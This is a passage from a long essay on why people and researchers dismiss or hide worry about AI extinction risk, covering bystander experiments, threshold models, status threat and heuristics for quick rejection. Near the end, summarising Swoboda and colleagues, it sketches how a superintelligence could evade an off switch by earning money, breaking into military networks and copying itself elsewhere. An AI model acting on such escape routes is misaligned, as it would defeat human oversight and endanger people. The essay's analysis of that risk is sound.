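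Fear of looking scared may not be the right explanation either. In another experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed they alone could hear it, and others believed one or four other people could too. Those who thought others were listening were slower to get help, although nobody could see how frightened they looked. According to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open psychology textbook, the usual explanation is that people feel less responsible when someone else could act. Many AI researchers could likewise think that if extinction were a real problem, someone whose job it is would surely be dealing with it.

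Grace found that many other things are hard to do in company for reasons unrelated to fear, such as wearing a cape, correcting a professor's equation, or walking out of a room because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling outside the window. This is possibly because a person who leaves a group is implicitly asking the others to follow, and if they don't, everyone sees that this person lacks the standing to lead them. To tell this apart from fear of looking scared, Grace suggested imagining getting up and saying, "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." That should make leaving harder for someone ashamed of being afraid, but easier for someone worried about seeming to give orders. Grace's intuition was that it would make leaving easier. Someone at the lab lunch could similarly say, "I know I worry too much, but this bothers me", and some people do find it easier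 to raise AI risk that way.

Outside the laboratory, bystanders often do intervene. The podcast Skeptoid describes research on video recordings of real public conflicts in three places, where somebody intervened about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were around. This is consistent with the seizure experiment, because if each of ten bystanders has only a 25% chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one of them will is 94%. The smoke experiment is harder to reconcile with the recordings, because a group of three was less likely to act than one person. A likely reason is that a fight is easy to recognize, whereas the students had to decide what the smoke was. AI risk is more like the smoke, because people have to decide whether there is a danger.

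### How silence can keep itself going

Each person in a group who hides a concern gives the others more reason to hide theirs, because they see one more colleague who seems untroubled. The economist Timur Kuran used this kind of concealment, known as preference falsification, to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised almost everyone. People who had been pretending to support a government stopped within a short time, because each person who stopped made it safer for the next.

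*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a simple model in which a few people can strongly affect what a group does. Each member has a threshold, the number or share of others who must do something before that person will do it too. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model works for any choice between two options whose drawbacks depend on how many others choose each one. One possible use he lists is bystanders deciding whether to help.

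Imagine 100 researchers who are all privately worried about AI. One has a threshold of 0 and will speak whatever the others do. One has a threshold of 1 and will speak after one colleague has. One has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The number of people speaking in each round is the number whose threshold is no higher than the count of speakers in the round before:

1. The person with threshold 0 speaks, so there is one speaker.
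2. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, so there are two.
3. That is enough for the person with threshold 2, so there are three.
4. One more person joins in every round, until all 100 are speaking.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still speaks, but the other 99 stay silent because none of them is willing to speak after hearing only one colleague. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and everyone's private opinion is the same as before.

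An outsider would describe the two groups very differently. In Granovetter's example, newspapers would report that a crowd of radicals had rioted in the first case, and that a "demented troublemaker" had broken a window in front of solid citizens in the second. A visitor to the second lab would likewise see one crank among 99 sensible sceptics. Granovetter warns that it is risky to infer what individuals think from what the group does. The same caution applies to a lab where everybody talks about extinction, because many of them may have joined in only after their colleagues had.

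The collapse from 100 speakers to one results partly from the model's strict rules. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that Granovetter's article contained no empirical test. They also let people in the model sometimes act a little before their threshold or fail to act once it is reached. In one version, people deviate from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, but much more often when the number of speakers is close to their threshold. After the first researcher speaks, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 has about a 45% chance of speaking anyway, and many others have smaller chances. The probability that none of them speaks in the next round is about 1%. In their simulations, this small amount of randomness removed most of the model's sensitivity to a single missing person.

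One gap in the thresholds probably wouldn't keep people quiet in a real lab, where they make unguarded remarks all the time. Silence lasts longer when hardly anyone is willing to speak early, or when others can't hear those who do. Granovetter noted that people respond to those they are connected to, not to the whole group. A researcher in Toronto may never learn that three in London have started to speak. Macy and Evtushenko found that a group with too few early speakers can stay quiet for a long time and then change suddenly when a few people happen to speak at once. From outside, this would look like a mass change of mind.

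Researchers can have thresholds for good reasons unrelated to fear. A careful researcher might want to hear that several colleagues had reached the same conclusion before taking it seriously. The model also assumes that the researchers are privately worried. If 90 of the 100 think the argument is bad, they will stay silent because they have no worry to express. Politicians who express more concern in private than in public are better evidence of hidden worry than silence in a lab is.

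### When the wrong people say it

The lab story suggests that people may judge the risk argument by who else believes it. A writer called Trevor took this idea much further in a 2023 forum post, *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*. Trevor claims that people avoid ideas they associate with low-status people because they expect to lose status by taking those ideas seriously. If an idea's most visible supporters are ridiculous, others will stop thinking about it. One of Trevor's examples is the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, which many people dismissed because they came to associate it with right-wing conspiracy theorists.

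This part of the view is plausible. In the welfare experiment that Ditto and colleagues describe, Democrats and Republicans judged the same policy by which party supported it. Considering the messenger can be reasonable, since people who have been wrong about many things are more likely to be wrong about the next one. But it is a mistake when the messenger's faults have nothing to do with the subject. For example, a LessWrong user's annoying opinions about diversity training are not evidence about whether machines will resist being switched off.

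But Trevor also gave a more than 70% chance that governments and intelligence agencies deliberately exploit this weakness, and claimed that the large technology companies have probably already built and tested powerful ways of steering people's thoughts. The supposed method is to test different combinations of social media posts on millions of people and keep whichever ones change their opinions. Trevor argues mainly that the companies have the data and a reason to use it, and adds that such attacks would be nearly impossible to distinguish from ordinary foolishness. If so, the lack of visible evidence neither refutes nor supports the claim, and Trevor's confidence needs some other basis.

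Many readers objected to Trevor's post. One replied that almost nothing in it was true. This reader said that people have always been able to discredit an idea by having a disreputable person repeat it, so the weakness was not new, and that AI companies were too busy building AI to work on mind control. Trevor answered that he meant intelligence agencies and companies such as Facebook, not OpenAI. Another reader thought it about 70% likely that somebody had used the tactic on purpose, but saw no evidence that AI companies were using it against people who worry about extinction. This reader pointed out that the heads of the major AI companies had signed the extinction statement, which would be odd if they were trying to discredit the idea. A third reader disputed Trevor's claim that mostly cranks discussed Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance, saying that Snowden had given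 widely watched interviews to mainstream programmes and received favourable coverage in the New York Times and the Guardian.

Perhaps the most useful reply was that no one needs to plan any of this, because activists naturally pick the opponents who are easiest to mock, and so the silliest supporters of any idea get the most attention. Trevor agreed that most of these "clowns" are not part of an attack. Unplanned selection would be enough to explain why someone who has heard the risk argument only from its most embarrassing supporters expects it to be nonsense.

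### Does fear change what people believe?

Someone who conforms in public may still think what they thought before. *Social Influence*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, describes Solomon Asch's experiments, in which students answered easy visual questions. They were wrong less than 1% of the time when alone, but when several actors had just given the same wrong answer aloud, the students went along with it more than a third of the time. Their spoken answers don't show whether they had begun to doubt their eyes or knew the answer was wrong and said it anyway.

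The students in the smoke-filled room appeared to have changed their beliefs. Those who hadn't reported the smoke all told the experimenters afterwards that they had decided it wasn't from a fire. They thought it was steam, air-conditioning vapour, or smog meant to imitate a city, and two suggested a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley concluded that other people's calm had changed how the students interpreted the smoke. But people who have just sat coughing in a smoky room have an obvious reason to tell the experimenter that they never thought it was dangerous. They also denied having paid much attention to the others, though the results show that the others had made a large difference.

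The time students took to notice the smoke is better evidence, because it didn't depend on what they said. The experimenters could see a slight startle when a student noticed it. Students who were alone typically took less than 5 seconds, whereas the first person to notice in a group typically took 20. Latané and Darley thought that people in company keep their eyes on their own work to avoid seeming to stare. So company can affect what people notice before they have formed any opinion to hide. Similarly, a researcher who never reads about AI risk because it is considered a subject for cranks would sincerely believe that the risk is unfounded, and an anonymous survey would find no hidden worry.

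Anonymous surveys provide limited evidence on whether people fear ridicule. If people report no more worry about AI anonymously than under their own names, either they don't fear ridicule or the fear has already shaped what they think.

Researchers could separate these possibilities with an experiment in which everyone reads the same argument. Beforehand, they would tell all participants that their colleagues find the subject ridiculous, so that everyone had the same information about who disagrees. They would also tell a random half that they will have to defend their opinion in front of those colleagues, while the other half would expect to talk to nobody. After reading the argument, everyone would write down a private estimate of the risk, which no colleague would see. If the people expecting an audience gave lower private estimates, and still did so a month later when the audience was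 gone, the prospect of ridicule would have changed their beliefs. If their private estimates matched everyone else's and they played down the risk only when speaking to their colleagues, they would have been hiding what they thought.

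## How AI threatens people's standing, and which way that pushes them

AI can lower people's standing by outperforming them at what they are respected for, even if nobody disapproves of their opinions. Turing (1950) thought that this prospect already influenced what people believed about machines. He answered several objections to the idea that machines could think in the paper where he proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in a written conversation. One was the "heads in the sand" objection that Yampolskiy later listed, which amounts to hoping that machines can't think.

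Turing said that people seldom admit openly to hoping machines can't think because the consequences would be dreadful, but that this feeling affects most people who consider the subject. He thought people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer that superiority to be necessary, because then humans couldn't lose their commanding position. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection deserved a refutation, and suggested consolation instead.

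Turing gave no evidence for the remark about intellectual people, and he was an obvious exception to it himself. He also described critics who granted that machines could do many things but insisted that none would ever have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were mostly generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, which were ugly and did one narrow job each. A professor in 1950 who doubted that machines could think may have been doing the same, rather than protecting their own standing.

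### Denial or exaggeration

If Turing was right, we would expect people whose standing rests on their intellect to underestimate what AI can do, and so to see little danger in it. But the same threat to their standing could make them exaggerate the danger. Someone who resents being outdone by AI has a reason to want it stopped, and it is more respectable to cite the survival of humanity than to admit to wounded pride.

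Denial and exaggeration affect different parts of a person's estimate. The chance that superintelligence causes extinction is the chance that somebody builds it, multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction once built. Suppose a person with nothing at stake puts these at 50% and 10%, which makes the overall risk 5%. Denial might lower the 50% to 10%, for a risk of 1%. Exaggeration might raise the 10% to 50%, for a risk of 25%. Someone who did both would be back at 5%, and their answer would look normal in a survey that covered only the overall risk. Doing both is plausible, since plenty of people think AI is overrated and also that it would be a disaster if it worked.

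A theory that says status threat can lead people either to deny AI's abilities or to warn of its dangers can explain any opinion an intellectual might hold, unless it also specifies who will respond in which way. Perhaps people deny AI's abilities while it is weak and warn of its dangers once its successes become hard to dispute. In that case, the people with the most to lose should become more worried as AI improves. But so should people who are just following the evidence, so growing worry would not show that status threat is the cause.

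### Weak criticisms from people with something to lose

Kumar, Themelis and two other members of a Boston University research group argue in a 2026 essay that self-interest is distorting intellectuals' opinions of AI. Writers, artists and academics have long had a near-monopoly on certain mental skills. AI may make these skills cheap and abundant, which would threaten both their incomes and their status. They therefore feel a strong need to condemn AI and take up whatever criticisms are available, good or bad. Other writers supply these criticisms because doing so earns them attention. People whose work is safe then join in, partly because they trust their friends and partly because opposing AI has become a sign of moral seriousness in their circles.

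The essay examines three criticisms that the group considers weak: that chatbots are too unreliable for serious intellectual work, that using them does great environmental damage, and that training them on people's writing and art is theft. The group calculates that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes a year, roughly 1,300 times as much.

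Showing that a criticism is weak doesn't show why people believe it. Kumar and colleagues mention that many critics have used only models that are several years out of date, which would explain a low opinion of chatbots without any threat to status. Their best evidence of a motive is that intellectuals used to celebrate remixing and file-sharing and treat companies that enforced copyright strictly as villains, yet many now want strict protection against AI companies. But someone who always sides with the weaker party could make the same change, backing music fans against record labels then and illustrators against technology companies now.

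Of the three criticisms, only the one about unreliability implies that AI isn't capable. A capable AI could still use too much electricity or be trained on stolen books. The essay lists extinction, through rogue AI or human misuse, among the better arguments critics could make, and it doesn't claim that intellectuals deny the risk. So if the group is right, status threat leads intellectuals to choose poor reasons for opposing AI, and may distract them from the extinction argument without making them reject it.

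The psychologist Paul Bloom, quoted in the essay, compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. But taxi drivers also know a lot about their trade, and some of their complaints about Uber may be correct. Kumar and colleagues accept that the same is true of academics, and say that their own arguments have to hold up without the claim about motives. They are academics and students themselves, and their views on AI range from cautious optimism to extreme worry, so members of the threatened group can evidently still disagree about AI.

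### The charge of male status anxiety

The opposite accusation, that threatened people exaggerate the danger, turns up in a collection of arguments that Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, extracted from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. One guest, whom their catalogue doesn't name, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Prominent men in science have often been the smartest people around them.
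2. An AI smarter than they are threatens their status and their sense of who they are.
3. The threat leads them to campaign against AI and colours what they say about extinction.
4. Talk of existential risk therefore reflects male status anxiety and not an objective assessment.

Only this guest made the argument, whereas six guests blamed complacency and denial for delays in making AI safe. Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why people hold their views, so they don't endorse either accusation.

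The third step is the argument's weakest. A man used to being the cleverest person in the room could protect his pride more directly by saying that the machine isn't really clever. To warn about superintelligence, he has to concede that a machine could outdo him at nearly everything. The conclusion also doesn't follow, because a man could be anxious about his status and still assess the risk correctly.

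Koçak and colleagues' statistics give the accusation a little support. Women on the podcast were less likely than men to draw pessimistic rather than neutral conclusions, even after controlling for profession, subject and date. But this result pools everything guests said about AI, including its effects on jobs and relationships, so it doesn't show that men worry more about extinction specifically. The women Fridman invites may also differ from the men in ways these controls miss.

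The same analysis found that academics were more often pessimistic than leaders and technical staff from industry. This could support either the view that people who make a living from their intellect exaggerate the danger or the view that people who sell AI downplay it.

### What people do when reminded that AI is improving

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford University, became interested in the subject when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players at the board game Go. They noticed that people discussing such victories often sounded defensive and soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. The researchers suspected that people would protect their sense of being special by changing their idea of what makes someone human.

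*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) tested this with a list of 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic and language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. These three resemble items on Turing's list of things that machines would supposedly never do. In a preliminary survey, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. They rated humans higher on all 20, with a small gap for the shared attributes and a large one for the distinctive ones.

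Humans came out ahead on every attribute, even "doing computations", at which machines have beaten people for decades. This looks like the denial Turing described, but the wording could also explain it, since some people may think a calculator gives answers without "doing" anything.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin had also expected that group to rate logic and the other shared attributes as less essential, but it didn't. Further experiments checked other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. One of these experiments found the same shift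 when people were merely told that AI was advancing. Santoro and Monin report nearly 5,000 participants across the four experiments.

An experiment with about 400 people in each group will usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. If the real difference were that small, a randomly chosen reader of the AI article would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the tree article only about 56% of the time. A reliable shift in the average can therefore leave most people's opinions largely unchanged.

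The shift could also happen without anyone feeling threatened. People may take "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart", and the answer then depends on the comparison. Language sets humans apart from trees, but what sets them apart from chatbots is having a family and a sense of humour. This reading would also explain why nobody treated logic as less essential, although someone protecting their pride might likewise find it easier to emphasise humour than to dismiss logic.

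If the participants did feel threatened, they responded by giving more weight to what they thought AI couldn't do, without giving less weight to what it could. Neither denial nor exaggeration predicts this response. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar, and they say it is an open question whether people who now use chatbots every day still react this way.

Newer research is mixed. Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that when an AI seems to have social and emotional abilities, people credit it with a more humanlike mind and come to see actual people as more like the machine. Santoro and Monin's participants instead emphasised the difference between people and machines.

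*Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat* (2026) looked at feelings of threat more directly, in six studies of how willing people say they are to work with AI. The researchers predicted that the more people felt AI threatened human uniqueness, the less a robot's humanlike appearance would appeal to them. But they asked about this feeling only after asking about willingness to work with the robot. Someone who had just turned down a robot colleague might have reported feeling threatened to justify the refusal, so the results can't show whether the feeling or the refusal came first.

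People also tend to judge art less favourably when they believe AI made it. They could be denying what AI can do, but they may simply value the effort they imagine a human artist put in. Perceived danger doesn't seem to depend mainly on the attributes people reserve for humans. In experiments that led people to picture AI as either sentient or autonomous, autonomy raised their sense of threat more than sentience did, even though feelings are among the things people most often consider uniquely human. An autonomous AI is also closer to what the extinction argument describes, so these people may have been responding to a plausible danger rather than to a threat to their standing.

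### Standing or money?

A translator who loses her clients to AI loses income and respect at the same time. If she then becomes hostile to AI, it is hard to tell which loss caused it. Political scientists and sociologists had the same problem when explaining why Americans elected Donald Trump in 2016.

*Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (Mutz, 2018) compared voters' answers in 2012 and 2016. It found that changes in people's finances had little effect on which candidate they preferred, although many commentators had attributed Trump's victory to people who had lost jobs or fallen behind financially. Mutz concluded that members of high-status groups, such as white Americans, felt that their position was slipping, both within the country and because the United States might no longer dominate the world economy. She studied a threat to a group's rank,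 whereas AI threatens individuals by outdoing them at something, but both kinds of threat are equally hard to distinguish from a threat to income.

Morgan (2018), in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*, reanalysed Mutz's data and disagreed with her. One of Mutz's two surveys questioned people only once, in 2016, and Morgan thought economic interests and status threat were too closely connected in it for anyone to work out their relative importance. The other survey followed the same people over four years, and he found its results consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status.

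Much of the dispute was about what to count as status. Mutz told an interviewer that the public doesn't think of trade as an economic issue, and Morgan argued that this assumption drove Mutz's conclusions. A steelworker may oppose a trade agreement because he resents his country's decline, or because he expects the agreement to close his steelworks. Morgan also thought that Mutz defined economic hardship too narrowly, as current or recent trouble with money. *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* makes the related point that changes within a single election cycle can't reveal the effects of a long economic decline. Mutz (2018) answered the critique in *Response to Morgan*, and Fiorina (2024) uses the exchange to illustrate how one researcher can treat a variable as cultural and another can treat it as economic.

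Researchers who study attitudes to AI will face both difficulties. If expected loss of income and expected loss of respect were correlated at 0.9, a survey would need about five times as many people to estimate the separate effect of each as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated. A larger survey wouldn't help if the questions mixed the two. Someone who agrees that "AI will make my skills worthless" could be thinking of their salary, their reputation or both. Kumar and colleagues also mix livelihoods and status, and their argument works equally well if intellectuals are worried only about money.

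Some people have only their intellectual reputation or only their income at stake. A retired professor has a reputation for cleverness but no salary to lose, while a warehouse worker who was never admired for his intellect may expect a robot to take his job. If retired professors misjudged AI as badly as working ones did, and warehouse workers didn't, pride would be a more likely explanation than fear of losing income. Age and education would still complicate the comparison, since retired professors may have used AI less.

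None of these studies links the threat of being outdone to beliefs about extinction. Santoro and Monin asked what makes people human, Mutz studied votes, and the newer experiments measured how people regard robots, artworks and each other. Even if people do feel outdone by AI, that feeling could push their beliefs about extinction either way. Someone who read Santoro and Monin's AI article and decided that love matters more than ever might conclude that machines will never be serious rivals, or that a very clever machine without love would be extremely dangerous.

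## The view that quick rejection is often reasonable

The brother at the dinner table hears many alarming claims besides his sister's. A colleague tells him that phone masts cause cancer, he sees a video about banks failing by spring, and he gets a leaflet about the end of the world. Looking into each claim properly would take up most of his life, so he has to reject nearly all of them without investigating. Defenders of quick rejection think he does the same with the argument about AI, and that his response can be explained without fear, guilt or pride.

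### Rules for deciding what to ignore

The machine learning researcher David Krueger made this case even though he takes the danger seriously himself. In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, he suggests that one reason his colleagues dismiss existential risk is that they have never given it any time, and that on some level they may be right not to. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that takes little effort and usually gives the right answer. Krueger lists eight that tell a busy person not to worry about AI taking over:

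- The people who worry are outsiders, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and not experts.
- Every new technology has had its prophets of doom, and the world got better anyway.
- Nobody can explain concretely how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction, whose writers want to entertain.
- No test could prove it false.
- Extreme predictions seldom come true.
- The AI systems that a researcher trains at work are stupid.
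- The danger is too far off for anyone to foresee the details.

Krueger thinks many of these involve misunderstandings, and he wrote them from the perspective of someone who barely knows the arguments. He thinks researchers shouldn't refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect, but he is less sure they're obliged to consider a few headlines about Musk.

A senior safety researcher complained that the list deliberately stated good objections badly. Another reader gave the example of "No test could prove it false", which sounds silly as a general rule because people often have to act on claims about the future before they can check them. But researchers do better work when they find out quickly whether they are right, and they can't study extinction by trial and error. That difficulty had kept this reader out of the field for years.

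The writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, replied to *A list of good heuristics*. This writer knew the arguments and still found six of the eight rules compelling, all except those about outsiders and science fiction. Someone who writes a newsletter about AI safety is hardly avoiding the subject, so the rules can make people more sceptical even when they have no wish to avoid it.

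The failure of past prophets is probably the most familiar of the eight. It made the writer in The American Conservative doubt the warning about AI. Suppose people have predicted 50 times that a new technology would end humanity, and have been wrong every time. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, gives the next prediction a 1 in 52 chance of being right, or about 2%. It would take 998 failures to bring that down to 1 in 1,000. The starting assumption is very generous to prophets, so a sceptic can fairly choose a lower figure, but needs some reason besides the record to do so.

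Nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record of such predictions would show only failures, however well founded the warnings were. Warnings of smaller disasters avoid this problem, and their record is more mixed. Epidemiologists warned of a pandemic for years before Covid-19. Scientists also warned about damage to the ozone layer, and governments restricted the chemicals responsible, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the scientists were wrong.

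### Long arguments and enormous stakes

Doubt accumulates over a long argument about the future because each step is at best likely, whereas each step in a mathematical proof is certain. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 35% chance of being right. At 80% a step, the chance is about 11%. Grace's version of the AI argument has only three steps, but each contains several smaller ones.

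Some people go further and give almost no weight to abstract reasoning that lacks direct evidence, however many steps it has. A laboratory scientist who thinks this way might write "5%" when a survey asks for the chance that AI causes extinction, without holding any belief that matches the number. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, makes the related complaint that people who talk about superintelligence speculatively assume technology will reach it, then treat that assumption as a fixed constraint on policy, even though policy could decide whether to build such machines. It also accuses them of false precision for imitating mathematical rigour in moral and political arguments.

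Anyone who distrusts arguments built on a chain of "likely" steps should also distrust reassuring arguments built the same way. For an off switch to save people, somebody has to notice the danger in time and persuade whoever controls the machine to use the switch, and the switch has to work. If each of these three steps has a 90% chance of success, the plan works about 73% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities along one chain can also understate the risk of disaster, because several routes may lead to the same outcome.

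Krueger mentions that cautious people also guard against the reasoning in a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging. An unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens, if he refuses, to kill a quadrillion people in another world by magic. The man gives the threat a one in a trillion chance of being true. A quadrillion divided by a trillion is 1,000, so refusing would cause 1,000 deaths on average, and he should apparently hand over the wallet. If he lowers his estimate, the stranger can name a bigger number. Nearly everyone would keep the wallet, and a person who gave in to such threats would soon be poor.

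An advocate who says that even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, out of 8 billion people, is making a milder appeal of the same type. A listener can reasonably decline it, because there are endless one-in-a-million stories and nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion. But many people who worry about AI think the chance of extinction is substantial. The median machine learning researcher in the survey that Grace cited put it at 5%, which is much higher than the chance of the fires that homeowners insure against.

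### When people can't tell good arguments from bad

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes how he read Immanuel Velikovsky as a young man. Velikovsky rewrote ancient history and claimed that Venus had been a comet, and he seemed obviously right. Then Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously right that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. The rebuttals to the rebuttals had the same effect, and this continued for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence for a theory that contradicted all the others, so most of them had to be wrong, and Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say. If someone offers him a brilliant case against them, he will agree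 that it makes sense and not change his mind at all.

Alexander argues that if false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to a person as true ones, that person is right not to treat a convincing argument as evidence. He thinks most people are in this position on most subjects. A skilled talker could argue them into anything, so they protect themselves by refusing to accept arguments for things that sound weird. Even very clever people do this selectively. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent answer to Pascal's Mugging, yet has never met anyone who lives by its conclusion.

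Hearing a convincing argument may still be weak evidence that its conclusion is true. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that making a false claim convincing takes work, and that for many false claims nobody with ordinary resources could do it. If true claims get a convincing argument 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, hearing one should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. That would still be a small change for someone who started out very doubtful.

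Alexander admits that the rule keeps people believing whatever their circle already believes, even in circles where "astrology doesn't work" is the weird opinion. Somebody has to take strange arguments seriously, or nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong. He is glad that a few people do so and that most don't.

The essay defends the brother's refusal to be persuaded about AI, but not his reply that "we can just turn it off". Someone following Alexander's rule would tell his sister that she might have a point he couldn't judge. The brother's reply is itself an argument, and if he can't tell good arguments about superintelligence from bad ones, he has no more reason to trust his own than hers. Under the rule, he would also defer to experts, which works well for ancient history because the professors agree, but AI experts don't. Swoboda and colleagues note that the estimates of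 Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's most eminent researchers, differ so wildly that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. A layman who defers to a divided profession should end up unsure, rather than convinced that the sister is wrong.

### What one good argument should do to a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the brother starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will end humanity, or odds of 1 to 999, and that he is 20 times more likely to hear an argument as good as his sister's if the danger is real than if it isn't. His odds become 20 to 999, so his estimate rises to only about 2%.

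Counting cases makes it easier to see why the probability is this low even with such a good argument. Imagine 100,000 claims as strange as this one, of which 100 are true. Arguments this good exist for 40% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones. Someone who heard all of these arguments would hear 40 for true claims and 1,998 for false ones, and would be right to reject nearly all of them, even after finding them all impressive.

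Then he meets a second piece of evidence, as strong as the first and independent of it. The odds rise to 400 to 999, a probability of about 29%. A third such piece would raise the probability to about 89%. So a person can be right to dismiss the first argument even though dismissing the third would be a serious mistake.

This works only if he remembers the first piece of evidence. If he goes back to 1 in 1,000 after every conversation, he can hear ten independent arguments and be at 2% after each one, feeling every time that he has been perfectly reasonable. The second piece also has to be independent of the first. If a friend repeats something from the same book his sister read, he has learned almost nothing new and should stay near 2%.

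On these figures, if he looks for more arguments after that first dinner, he has about a 3% chance of finding a second one as good. If he looks properly and finds none, his belief should fall to about 1.2%. A 3% chance of learning something so important is worth one evening, but he could say the same about every other claim that has reached 2%, and there may be hundreds. A sensible compromise is to leave the searching to other people and listen again when someone he trusts brings him something new. He can stop listening to a source altogether once he finds that it is equally persuasive whether or not it is right.

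All these numbers are invented. The starting belief matters most, as it did for the two listeners in the earlier example. Krueger's rules are mainly reasons for a low starting belief, so the case for quick rejection depends on whether those rules suit this subject.

### Three popular objections

Most people who quickly reject the argument give a reason rather than cite a rule about what to ignore. In an analysis published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026, Swoboda and colleagues restated three popular objections as premises and conclusions to see whether they hold.

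The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long dominated policy in other industries, such as tobacco, usually by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the objection is largely unsupported, though they accept that some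 trade-offs may exist. A few political examples can't show how attention shifts among millions of people, but experimenters have since tested that directly.

Another objection is that AI could destroy humanity only through human frailty, such as recklessness, greed or ignorance. On this view, there are already good reasons to make people behave better, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of machines taking over. That conclusion doesn't follow, because finding out which human failings matter may require studying those scenarios. It is also doubtful that disaster requires frailty, since several researchers might each act carefully and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could call their failure to coordinate a frailty too, but if every mistake counts as frailty, the claim is true of all technology and offers no guidance.

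The brother's off switch is an example of the third objection, that humanity will pass many checkpoints where it can intervene. Before AI could end humanity, people would have to build a superintelligence, supply it with electricity and chips, automate the economy, give it access to weapons, and fail to turn it off. The researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that such a machine would protect humans because it would depend on them, as humans depend on plants for oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after the machine is built are weak. By definition it would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn its own money, break into military networks and store copies of itself elsewhere. They think not building it is more promising, but that requires people to recognise a dangerous system beforehand and all agree to hold back. No leading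 AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter asked for in 2023.

The case against the later checkpoints relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, people will first face machines that are only slightly better than humans at planning and hacking, and some of those machines may fail in visible ways. The answer "It would find a way" also invites the complaint that there is no concrete account of the disaster. So the off switch is a poor reason for confidence, but the reply to it doesn't prove that AI is dangerous. A listener who gave up all three objections could still think the risk is small because his initial estimate was 1 in 1,000.

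### How the rules have held up

Krueger's first rule, about outsiders, has failed because many experts now worry too. In April 2023, after the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about whether AI might kill everyone on Earth, Krueger asked in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) why more experts weren't speaking up. The next month many did, in a public statement that the heads of the leading AI companies also signed. Expert warnings have multiplied since. But many of these experts have read the same books and one another's papers, so a hundred signatures are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments.

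The objection that "it is far off" has held up almost as badly. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but even he had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very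 hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

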